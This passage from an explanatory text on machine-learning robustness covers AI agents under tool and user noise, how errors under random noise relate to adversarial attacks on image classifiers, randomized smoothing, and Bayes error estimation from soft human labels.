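ToolMaze also cannot provide an everyday failure rate, but for a different reason from AgentNoiseBench. Several tools can often do the same job, and the test places the fault on whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent is very unlikely to avoid it by luck. To estimate an everyday failure rate, a developer would need a record of how often the tools in use really break. If 5% of tasks involved a fault of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a warning would complete $0.95 \times 77.0 + 0.05 \times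 21.9$, or about 74% of all tasks, where 21.9 is its percentage completion rate on ToolMaze tasks with the fault.

### Practising on noise

Agents usually learn in simulated settings with little noise, so one remedy is to add noise during training. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, this way in *Learning to Act under Noise*. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the better attempts. Up to half of the attempts had user or tool noise, and the rest were clean. Training compared each attempt only with others of the same kind, clean or noisy, because a good attempt under noise could otherwise have looked poor beside an easy success. Chen and colleagues made the noise harsher whenever the gap between clean and noisy success fell below 5 points.

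On the shop tasks of τ²-bench, the larger model's results were:

| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | With AgentNoiseBench noise |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49.1% | 31.1% |
| Trained in clean settings only | 58.6% | 37.7% |
| Trained with some noise | 60.3% | 43.2% |

Training with noise improved performance under noise by 5.5 points and did not reduce performance without it. The gap between the two conditions narrowed only from about 21 points to about 17. Training on a mix of clean and noisy attempts worked better than training on noisy attempts alone. In a food-delivery test, the smaller model succeeded on 21.5% of noisy tasks after mixed training, 16% after clean training, and 13.25% after training in which every attempt had noise.

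Chen's team includes several of the people who built AgentNoiseBench. The training noise uses many of the same categories as the test, including failed calls, cut-off replies, misleading facts and contradictory users. A different model generated the training noise, so the agents didn't see the test examples, but they trained on the kinds of fault they later faced, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had discouraged for images. The experiment shows that agents can learn to handle familiar types of noise. Testing them on faults outside those categories, as LAION-C does for images, would show whether they had also become better at handling unfamiliar ones.

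## How errors under random noise relate to attacks

For a model with a flat decision boundary, the error rate under random noise determines the distance from an image to the nearest error. Developers could then estimate the model's exposure to attack by testing it on random noise, which takes little computation. This relation holds only partly for real networks.

### A flat boundary

Suppose a model classifies an image $x_0$ correctly and its decision boundary is flat, as it is for a linear classifier with two classes. The errors then fill the *half-space* on the far side of the boundary. Let $d$ be the $\ell_2$ distance from $x_0$ to the boundary, and let $u$ be the unit vector pointing along the shortest route there. An attacker who knows the model can cause an error by moving the image just over $d$ along $u$.

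Now add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. Only the part of the noise along $u$ matters, because movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it. That part is the sum of the terms $u_i \eta_i$. A sum of independent bell-curve variables follows a bell curve too, and its variance here is $\sigma^2 \sum u_i^2 = \sigma^2$, since $u$ has length 1. The model therefore errs with probability

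$$\mu = \Pr[\,u \cdot \eta > d\,] = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for any error rate below one half.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model with an error rate of 1% under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$, the nearest error lies at distance $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$. They compare this with the typical length of the noise in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values, or 3,072 numbers. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 3,072 terms that average $\sigma^2$, so the typical length is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$. The model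 classifies 99% of the noisy pictures correctly, yet its nearest error is about 24 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is.

The same formula gives the distances for other error rates:

| Error rate under noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
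| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |

Cutting the error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million would greatly reduce accidental failures, but it would only double the distance an attacker has to move an input.

### Why images have so much room for attacks

The half-space formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, $D$, but the typical length of the noise grows as $\sigma\sqrt{D}$. With only three dimensions, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a typical length of 0.17, less than the 0.23 that an attacker needs, so the attack would not be surprising. With 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the classification.

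*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. A random vector of length 1 spreads its length over $D$ coordinates, so its component along $u$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$. The image must therefore move about $d\sqrt{D}$ to cover a distance $d$ along $u$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so random noise must be nearly 400 times larger than the best attack to change the label.

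Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only for the worst combination of $m$ randomly chosen directions. The required length is then about $d\sqrt{D/m}$. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one that works with all of them, which may still be invisible on a large photograph. In one demonstration, they restricted the search to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled across the picture. The result looked identical to the original photograph, but the network labelled it a pineapple. Most of the danger therefore comes from the search rather than from having every direction available.

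Their proof for nonlinear classifiers requires the boundary between each pair of nearby classes to be nearly flat on the scale of the distances involved. They tested the prediction on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, searching for perturbations in random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input's dimensions. On average, the perturbation needed to change the classification was 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. The guarantee is much looser for a single random direction than for a few hundred, because one direction may happen to run almost parallel to the boundary.

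*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other types of noise, including sparse noise, which alters only some pixels, and noise that is correlated between pixels.

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Real error sets needn't be half-spaces. They could be scattered bubbles or thin sheets, and it might seem that some clever shape would let a model make errors under noise while keeping them all far from typical images. A theorem from the 1970s, the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, limits how far this can go. Suppose that Gaussian noise around $x_0$ lands in an error set $E$ with probability $\mu$. Then for any distance $\epsilon$, the share of noisy images that have an error within $\epsilon$ is at least

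$$\Pr[\,\mathrm{dist}(x, E) \le \epsilon\,] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

In words, of all the error sets that noise hits equally often, a half-space has the fewest noisy images close to an error. Setting the right-hand side to one half gives the form that Ford and colleagues use, in which the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is again the half-space distance.

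With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, at least half of all noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% are within 0.4. These bounds hold regardless of how the model works or how it was trained. If the error rate under noise is above zero, the formula limits how far most noisy images can be from an error, and that limit is usually small compared with the noise. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise, at $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate would have to fall below $10^{-15}$ for the limit to reach 5.

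The theorem applies to *noisy* images, though, and doesn't establish how close the clean image is to an error. Suppose that a model is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ usually has a length close to 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time. A typical noisy image is then only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean image is 5.71 away. No real network is likely to have errors arranged like this, but mathematics alone doesn't rule it out. Inferring from errors in noise that clean images are vulnerable to attack therefore requires evidence that real boundaries are roughly flat.

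Related theory shows that even when errors occupy only a small part of a high-dimensional sphere, most points on the sphere are close to an error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that this geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### How real networks compare

Ford and colleagues tested several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the model's error while keeping the total change within a set limit. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest error would be $2.33\sigma$ from the image.

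Most of the results lay close to that line. The largest exception was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest errors were further away than its performance under noise predicted. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error, but Gaussian noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

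The agreement is good evidence that attacks aren't surprisingly close given how these models handle noise, but it is less precise than it looks. Each plotted point is the median of 50 images, which hides individual exceptions, and the search stopped at a distance of 1. For a single image, the rate of one kind of error under noise can't be used to predict the distance to the nearest error of any kind. For example, with noise at $\sigma = 0.08$ added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, which is fairly close to the prediction. But an attack free to choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

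The fit was even closer for noisy images. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy. In all five models, the median distance to an error was near the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows. A model could increase that distance much further only by making fewer errors under noise, which is mainly how adversarial training had improved the CIFAR-10 network.

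The exception was an adversarially trained network for MNIST, the handwritten digits. It withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network but handled most kinds of noise worse:

| Accuracy on MNIST | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise limited to the 100 main directions of variation in the noise-free data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
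| Random smooth warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the network has learned to *threshold* its input, in effect rounding each pixel to black or white, which suits black-and-white digits. If it rounds at 0.5, halfway between black and white, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push a pure black or white pixel across the threshold. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ has the same total length as that attack at full strength, but its change to each pixel isn't capped, so it pushes about 5% of the pixels (some 37 of 784) across in the harmful direction. The threshold makes the boundary far from flat, so the half-space formula doesn't apply.

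This exception means that poor results under noise don't refute a defence, though they are a good reason to suspect it. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, such as compressing or randomly resizing each image, that other researchers had already broken. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have given reason to doubt them before anyone designed a stronger attack. But the MNIST network would also have failed such a test, even though its resistance to small changes was real.

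### Attacks that leave the data behind

Ford and colleagues wrote about errors on noisy inputs, not ordinary ones. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested whether attacks find the same sort of mistake that a model makes on ordinary inputs, and found that they usually don't.

They needed data whose right answers are known exactly, so they generated it. Each picture shows a curve on a 60-by-60 grid, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a list of 1,200 random numbers, called the *latent code*, into a curve. It then calculates the answer from the geometry and draws the picture. The pictures the program can draw form the *data manifold*. It is a tiny part of all possible pictures, because most combinations of 3,600 pixel values look nothing like a curve.

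Kindermans and Staats trained a standard network, ResNet-34, on 66 million of these pictures, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet. The network reached 98.75% accuracy on new pictures. To measure how hard a picture is, they changed its latent code step by step until the correct answer changed. Most of the network's ordinary errors were on curves that people would find hard too. Of the pictures it got wrong, 53% were so close to the point where the correct answer changes that a barely visible change to the curve would be enough, compared with 6% of all pictures.

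They then attacked it in two ways. When the attack could change any pixel, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.15 that made the changes very hard to see, accuracy fell from 98.75% to 12.86%. The errors occurred almost everywhere, including on curves with a big, obvious loop. When the attack could change only the latent code, so that every result was still a proper drawing of a curve, accuracy was 94.8% at the most damaging of nine attack sizes. Changes larger than that did less harm because they often produced a curve that was easier to classify. Kindermans and Staats recalculated the right answer after each change, so turning one kind of curve into the other did not in itself count as a successful attack.

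In the third experiment, Kindermans and Staats retrained the network on pictures with Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.08$, which has a typical length of 4.8. An attack of length 0.15 stays well inside the region the training pictures cover. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on hard curves.

This fits the prediction that fewer errors under noise mean fewer errors within an attacker's reach. It counts against the idea that attacks only expose a model's everyday errors, since a model that was nearly perfect on the real data was still highly vulnerable to pixel attacks. The location of the errors matters as well as their number. Most of the errors here lay just off the manifold, where ordinary training supplied no examples.

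How far this carries over to photographs is uncertain. Nobody has a program that defines the manifold of natural images, so it is impossible to be sure whether an altered photograph has left it. Training with noise is also a much less effective defence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than it was here, and defending this way gets harder as images get larger. When the curves were drawn on a 120-by-120 grid, a proportionate attack of length 0.30 reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%, compared with 92.84% on the smaller grid.

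### Random changes as long as an attack

Ford and colleagues compared small adversarial changes with much larger random noise. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, compared attacks with random changes of the same size. This is the relevant comparison for a safety engineer who wants to know whether a successful attack is evidence about accidents. Even 700,000 random draws uncovered far fewer errors than an attack did, and the gap closed only when the permitted changes were large.

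The half-space picture predicts this apparent counterexample. In the CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, so an attacker allowed twice that distance easily succeeds. Gaussian noise with the same typical length, 0.46, moves each pixel by only about 0.008, and its chance of crossing the boundary is less than one in $10^{160}$. No practical amount of random testing would find that error. Noise is informative about attacks only when it is much larger than they are.

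To study the ground between the two extremes, Rossolini introduced noise that leans towards an attack. The procedure is:

1. Run an attack and record its direction $v$, scaled to length 1.
2. Draw Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation 1 in each of the $D$ dimensions.
3. Add the two as $\kappa v + z$, and rescale the sum to the size of the original budget.
4. Repeat, and count how often the model errs.

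The number $\kappa$ (kappa) sets the strength of the lean. At $\kappa = 0$ the noise has no preferred direction, and as $\kappa$ grows it converges on the attack itself. How much lean is a lot depends on the dimension, since the random part has a length of about $\sqrt{D}$. The cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they coincide, is on average about

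$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{D + \kappa^2}}.$$

Rossolini uses $\kappa^{*} = D^{1/4}$ as a reference value. For ImageNet pictures with 150,528 values, that is about 19.7, and the cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack is 0.05. The noise is still almost at right angles to the attack, at 87 degrees, but it points towards the attack much more than it would by chance. The choice of $\kappa^{*}$ is a convention rather than an optimum. In its favour, the images that failed most often under this noise tended to be those that failed most often under noise with no bias towards the attack. This correlation weakened quickly at higher values of $\kappa$.

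On ImageNet with $\epsilon = 4/255$ under $\ell_\infty$, a 20-step PGD attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image. Noise at $\kappa^{*}$, which was biased towards the direction the attack had found, caused errors only 1.5% of the time. An attack can therefore succeed on every image even when the model classifies correctly under nearly all perturbations of the same size, including those biased towards the attack direction.

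The results for a smaller network, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, show that stronger attacks can be worse guides to noise. The budget is again $4/255$, and $\kappa^{*}$ is about 7:

| Attack | Success of the attack itself | Errors under noise leaning towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (PGD) | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 step (FGSM) | 65.6% | 5.7% |
| Rossolini's attack, which searches with noise added | 81% | 6.7% |

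The one-step attack is crude, and researchers regard it as weak, but its direction was three times as harmful to noisy images as the 20-step attack's direction. A plausible explanation is that a long search can follow a winding path into a narrow pocket of errors, whereas a single step can succeed only where the errors cover a broad region. For the 20-step attack, $\kappa$ had to reach 61 before a quarter of the noisy images caused errors, and by then the noise was within about 42 degrees of the attack's direction.

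Attack success rates are thus a poor estimate of accidental failure, and researchers who use attacks to estimate it should choose ones that find broad error regions. However, a low error rate at $\kappa^{*}$ gives no assurance about the corruptions in a test like ImageNet-C. The noise used to measure that rate is independent from pixel to pixel before the lean is added, whereas corruptions such as fog and motion blur are correlated across pixels.

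### Tolerating a small share of failures

For accidents, adversarial risk is too strict, because a single bad change is enough to count an image as a failure. An average over all changes may be too lenient, because it can hide a few images that fail half the time. *Probabilistic robustness* lies between them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set a tolerance $\rho$ and count an image as a failure only if more than that share of random changes $\delta$ cause an error:

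$$R_\rho(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\; \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y\big] > \rho \;\Big].$$

In the earlier example of the 7s, where one change in a thousand causes an error, the adversarial risk is 1. The probabilistic risk is 0 with a tolerance of 1%, but 1 with a tolerance of 0.05%. A reported probabilistic risk therefore means little without the tolerance and the distribution of $\delta$.

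On a flat boundary, the tolerance makes an extraordinary difference. Suppose that $\delta$ is equally likely to be any change of $\ell_2$ length up to $\epsilon$. To withstand all of them, the boundary must be at least $\epsilon$ away. To withstand all but a share $\rho$, it need only be at a distance of about

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{D}}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho),$$

an approximation that Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, derives. This is the half-space formula once more, with $\epsilon/\sqrt{D}$ in place of $\sigma$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 1$ and a tolerance of 1%, the distance is 0.042 instead of 1. With a tolerance of one in a million it is still only 0.086.

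Robey and colleagues use this to explain why robustness to attack seems to reduce accuracy on clean data. They study two classes of data, each a Gaussian cloud, and compare the best possible accuracy with the best possible robustness. For any tolerance above zero, however small, the gap between the two shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$ as the dimension $D$ grows. The gap doesn't vanish when the tolerance is exactly zero, so in this idealised setting the whole loss of accuracy comes from requiring robustness in the last small fraction of cases.

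They also trained networks for this goal by drawing random changes and learning mainly from the worst of them. The results on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to $8/255$ per colour value, were:

| Training | Clean images | Under a PGD attack | Images right under at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

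The third network performed best under random changes and worst under attack. A developer who looked only at the last column would choose it, even though an attacker could defeat it on almost every image. Looking only at the middle column would lead the developer to give up nine points of clean accuracy for protection that a system without attackers may not need. Adversarial training also did somewhat better than ordinary training in the last column. *PRBench* (2025), the first benchmark of training methods for probabilistic robustness, reports that such gains are a common by-product of adversarial training.

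### Turning noise into a guarantee

Noise can also be part of a defence. *Randomised smoothing* takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, that decides by a vote. To classify $x$, it makes many copies with Gaussian noise, runs $f$ on each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far an attacker can move $x$ without changing the winner. If the leading class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the answer cannot change within an $\ell_2$ radius of

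$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With two classes this becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% of the votes agree, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$.

The resemblance to the half-space formula arises because Cohen and colleagues look for the arrangement of errors that would help an attacker most, knowing only that 1% of the noisy copies went to the other class. That arrangement is a half-space with its flat boundary facing the attacker's direction of movement. As the image moves towards the boundary, more of its noisy copies fall on the far side. The vote is tied when the image reaches the boundary, and the half-space formula gives the distance to it. With any other arrangement of the same errors, the attacker would have to move the image at least as far.

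The guarantee applies to the vote $g$, not to the underlying classifier $f$. $f$ may have an error at a distance of 0.02, as the panda network did, while $g$ can still be safe to a distance of 1, because few of the noisy copies land in one small pocket of errors. Good performance under noise does not give an unsmoothed classifier this guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues certified a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, trained on noisy images so that its votes would be reliable:

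| $\ell_2$ radius | Images right and certified to that radius | Accuracy of the same model without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These 2019 figures were the first practical guarantees this strong for full-size photographs, but the radii are small. A change of length 1 could alter a thousand colour values by 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, would alter each by a third of a step. Adding more noise increases the radii but lowers accuracy, because the classifier has to recognise objects in noisier images. The guarantee also doesn't cover blur or fog, which can easily move an image further than any radius in the table.

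### How many random tests are enough

All of these measures depend on estimating a failure rate from a limited number of draws. Suppose that a model's true failure rate under some kind of noise is $p$. The chance that $n$ independent draws all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large enough to make this less than 5%, a perfect run would have been unlikely, so a tester who sees one can reject that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives is

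$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. No failures in 100 draws bounds the failure rate at about 3%, and it takes about 300 clean draws to get to 1%. Robey and colleagues drew 100 random changes per image for one of their accuracy figures. That is plenty for an average over thousands of images, but too few to establish that any particular image fails less than 1% of the time.

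Cohen and colleagues use the same bound at a stricter confidence level of 99.9%, which raises the 3 to about 7. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8 times $\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet image with that many copies took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

The rule assumes that the draws are independent and come from the noise the system will meet in use. It doesn't carry over to attacks, as the half-space formula shows. Suppose that a tester draws 700,000 random changes to a full-size photograph and sees no failures. The rule then puts the failure rate below 4.3 in a million. If the boundary is flat, a rate of 4.3 in a million means that the nearest error is 4.45 standard deviations away, while the noise itself has a length of 388 standard deviations. An attack about 87 times smaller than the noise could therefore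 still succeed.

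## Data with more than one right answer

Even a perfect model will sometimes disagree with the recorded label of an ambiguous input. How often this happens depends on the data, and it limits the accuracy any model can reach. To find that limit, researchers estimate how likely each answer is to be right, usually by asking many people.

### Where ambiguity comes from

An input may lack the information needed to label it. For example, a photograph shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels may not show whether an animal is a cat or a dog. An object can also belong to two classes at once, as a sofa bed does. A question may leave out something that the answer depends on. Both 256 and 21 are defensible answers to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" because the game has 256 levels in total but only 21 before the difficulty stops rising. People with all the information may still disagree, for example about whether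 an email is polite.

The remedy depends on the cause. A sharper photograph may settle the question of the cat, and a system can allow two labels for the sofa bed, but no extra information will make everyone agree about politeness. A chatbot can ask which levels the user means. *Position*, a paper about uncertainty in chatbots (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), points out that such a question can remove uncertainty that looked irreducible at the start of the conversation.

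### Fifty votes per picture

CIFAR-10H is a widely used collection of label distributions for images, introduced by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. The team asked 2,571 online workers to label the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, which show six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Each worker saw 200 pictures, 20 from each class, and clicked one of ten labels arranged around the picture. After every 20 trials, the team showed an obvious picture to check that the worker was paying attention. They removed 14 workers who got too many of these wrong, which left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per picture.

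The share of votes for each label is an estimate of its probability. If 31 of 51 people choose "cat" and 20 choose "dog", the soft label is 61% cat and 39% dog. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true split could easily be 55 to 45 or 68 to 32.

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are small. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects, so a few dozen votes on each would reveal little. But people disagree completely about some CIFAR-10 pictures. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) shows one labelled "deer" in the dataset that the annotators couldn't identify as a deer.

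### The lowest possible error rate

The best that a classifier can do with an input $x$ is to choose its most probable label, which is wrong with the remaining probability. The average of that remainder over all inputs is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach:

$$R^{*} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,1 - \max_c P(c \mid x)\,\right].$$

Suppose 80% of the pictures in a test are clear, and people split 60/40 between two labels on each of the rest. The Bayes error is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. If each recorded label comes from one randomly chosen person, a perfect model, which always gives the more likely label, scores 92%. If the recorded label is the majority choice, the same answers score 100%. With single-person labels, a model that picked labels at random in proportion to their probabilities would be right on only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the ambiguous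 pictures, and so on 90.4% of the whole test.

Developers who know the Bayes error can tell when further improvement is impossible. They can also spot suspicious results, such as a model scoring 96% on the single-label test. That score would be well above the limit, which could mean that the test labels had leaked into the model's training data.

### Estimating the limit from votes

Ishida and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, turned the formula into an estimate for tasks with two classes. If $\eta_i$ is the probability that input $i$ belongs to the first class, the estimate is

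$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(\eta_i,\; 1-\eta_i).$$

The calculation uses only the probabilities, so a hospital could publish them without releasing any scans. Given 10,000 exact probabilities, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error with 95% confidence.

Real soft labels are not exact. One problem is that having few votes makes the estimate too low. Suppose three people vote on a figure with a true split of 60/40. The probability that they all agree is $0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$, and in that case the figure contributes nothing to the estimate. Otherwise it contributes one third. The average contribution is therefore 0.24 instead of 0.40.

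Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that this bias is never upward and derived a much tighter limit on its size. Their example is CIFAR-10H with its classes merged into animals and vehicles. For 10,000 pictures with 50 votes each, the earlier limit was 0.557, which is no help because a two-class Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. The new limit is 0.00276. It is tighter because the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ for clear pictures with $m$ votes each, and at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$ only near an even split. But 0.00276 is still more than five times a strong model's error rate of 0.0005 on this task, so it can't establish how close that model is to the best possible.

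The other problem is that the people voting may have seen something different from the people who made the original labels. The CIFAR-10 pictures came from internet searches for the class names and were shrunk afterwards. The CIFAR-10H workers saw the shrunken versions and had more trouble. The Bayes error estimated from their votes is higher than the strong model's error rate. Since no model can beat the Bayes error except by luck, the votes probably overstate the ambiguity. Some of the disagreement must reflect the limits of human eyesight and attention, not a lack of information in the pictures.

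Ushio and colleagues correct for this with *isotonic calibration*. The method sorts the pictures by their share of "animal" votes, then finds the probabilities that best fit the original labels without decreasing as that share rises. Suppose 99% of the pictures with about 70% animal votes have the original label "animal". Calibration raises their probability from 0.70 to about 0.99, and each picture's contribution to the Bayes error drops from 0.30 to 0.01.

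The proof requires the votes to put the pictures in the right order, but their exact values don't matter. Calibration alone is not enough to estimate the Bayes error correctly. If half of all pictures show animals, a probability of 0.5 for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% even if every picture is unmistakable.

The Bayes error of real data is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues compared calibration methods by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimated error rose by the right amount. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most of the six datasets. Beta calibration, a common alternative, was nearly eight times as far off on CIFAR-10. The theory so far covers only two-class problems.

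### Training on the whole distribution

Most classifiers output a probability for every class but learn from a single label per example. Soft-label training uses the full set of votes instead. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is

$$L = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of votes for class $c$ and $q_c$ is the model's probability for it. For the figure that is 60% a 7 and 40% a 1, a model that gives those same probabilities has a loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that is 99% sure of the 7 has a loss of 1.85. If training uses only the majority label, the order reverses, and the overconfident model has a loss of 0.01 against 0.51. Majority labels thus train a model to be certain where people disagree.

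In 2019, Peterson and colleagues found that soft labels modestly improved accuracy. Averaged over eight types of network, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a less similar set of photographs. They also reported that the networks were more resistant to adversarial attacks.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, ran a newer comparison on three datasets. In ChaosNLI, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in POPQUORN they rate how polite a text is. The third dataset consists of 1,103 pictures selected from CIFAR-10H, many of them disputed. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on top of a large network with fixed parameters, and repeated the training ten times. They measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes with the *Kullback–Leibler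 (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two match.

| Dataset | Votes per example | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Distance from votes, majority labels | Distance from votes, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

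Accuracy improved clearly only on ChaosNLI, but the models' probabilities moved closer to the votes on all three datasets, with the distance falling by 13%, 16% and 32%. Singh and colleagues give 32% as the average, but the mean of these three figures is about 20%. The models' uncertainty also tracked human disagreement better. On ChaosNLI the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

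Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their votes are the correct training target rather than a noisy measurement of a single truth. This is convincing for politeness, where people's judgement is the only thing to predict, but less so for CIFAR-10H, where the votes also reflect how well people could see the images. Six or seven votes also give only a rough estimate of any distribution.

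Soft labels could also help because asking more people corrects some wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They recruited 480 people to label handwritten MNIST digits and artificial digits that a program made by blending two real ones. About six people judged each picture, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones, whose original labels came from a model.

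They then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The table shows the range of accuracy gains across the networks, in percentage points, measured against the new majority labels.

| Test digits | Gain from correcting the labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
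| Blended, annotators agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Blended, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Soft labels helped beyond correcting mistakes, and they helped more on the blended digits, which are more ambiguous overall. But among the blended digits, the gain was about as large where annotators agreed as where they disagreed, so the ambiguity of the individual test digit can't fully explain it. Soft labels had a more striking effect on the models' probabilities. For the best of the three networks, they cut the distance between its probabilities and the annotators' votes on disputed handwritten digits from 1.66 to 0.67. These are small networks on simple pictures, but the result suggests that six careful annotators per picture can be enough to make soft labels useful.

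### When some errors matter less

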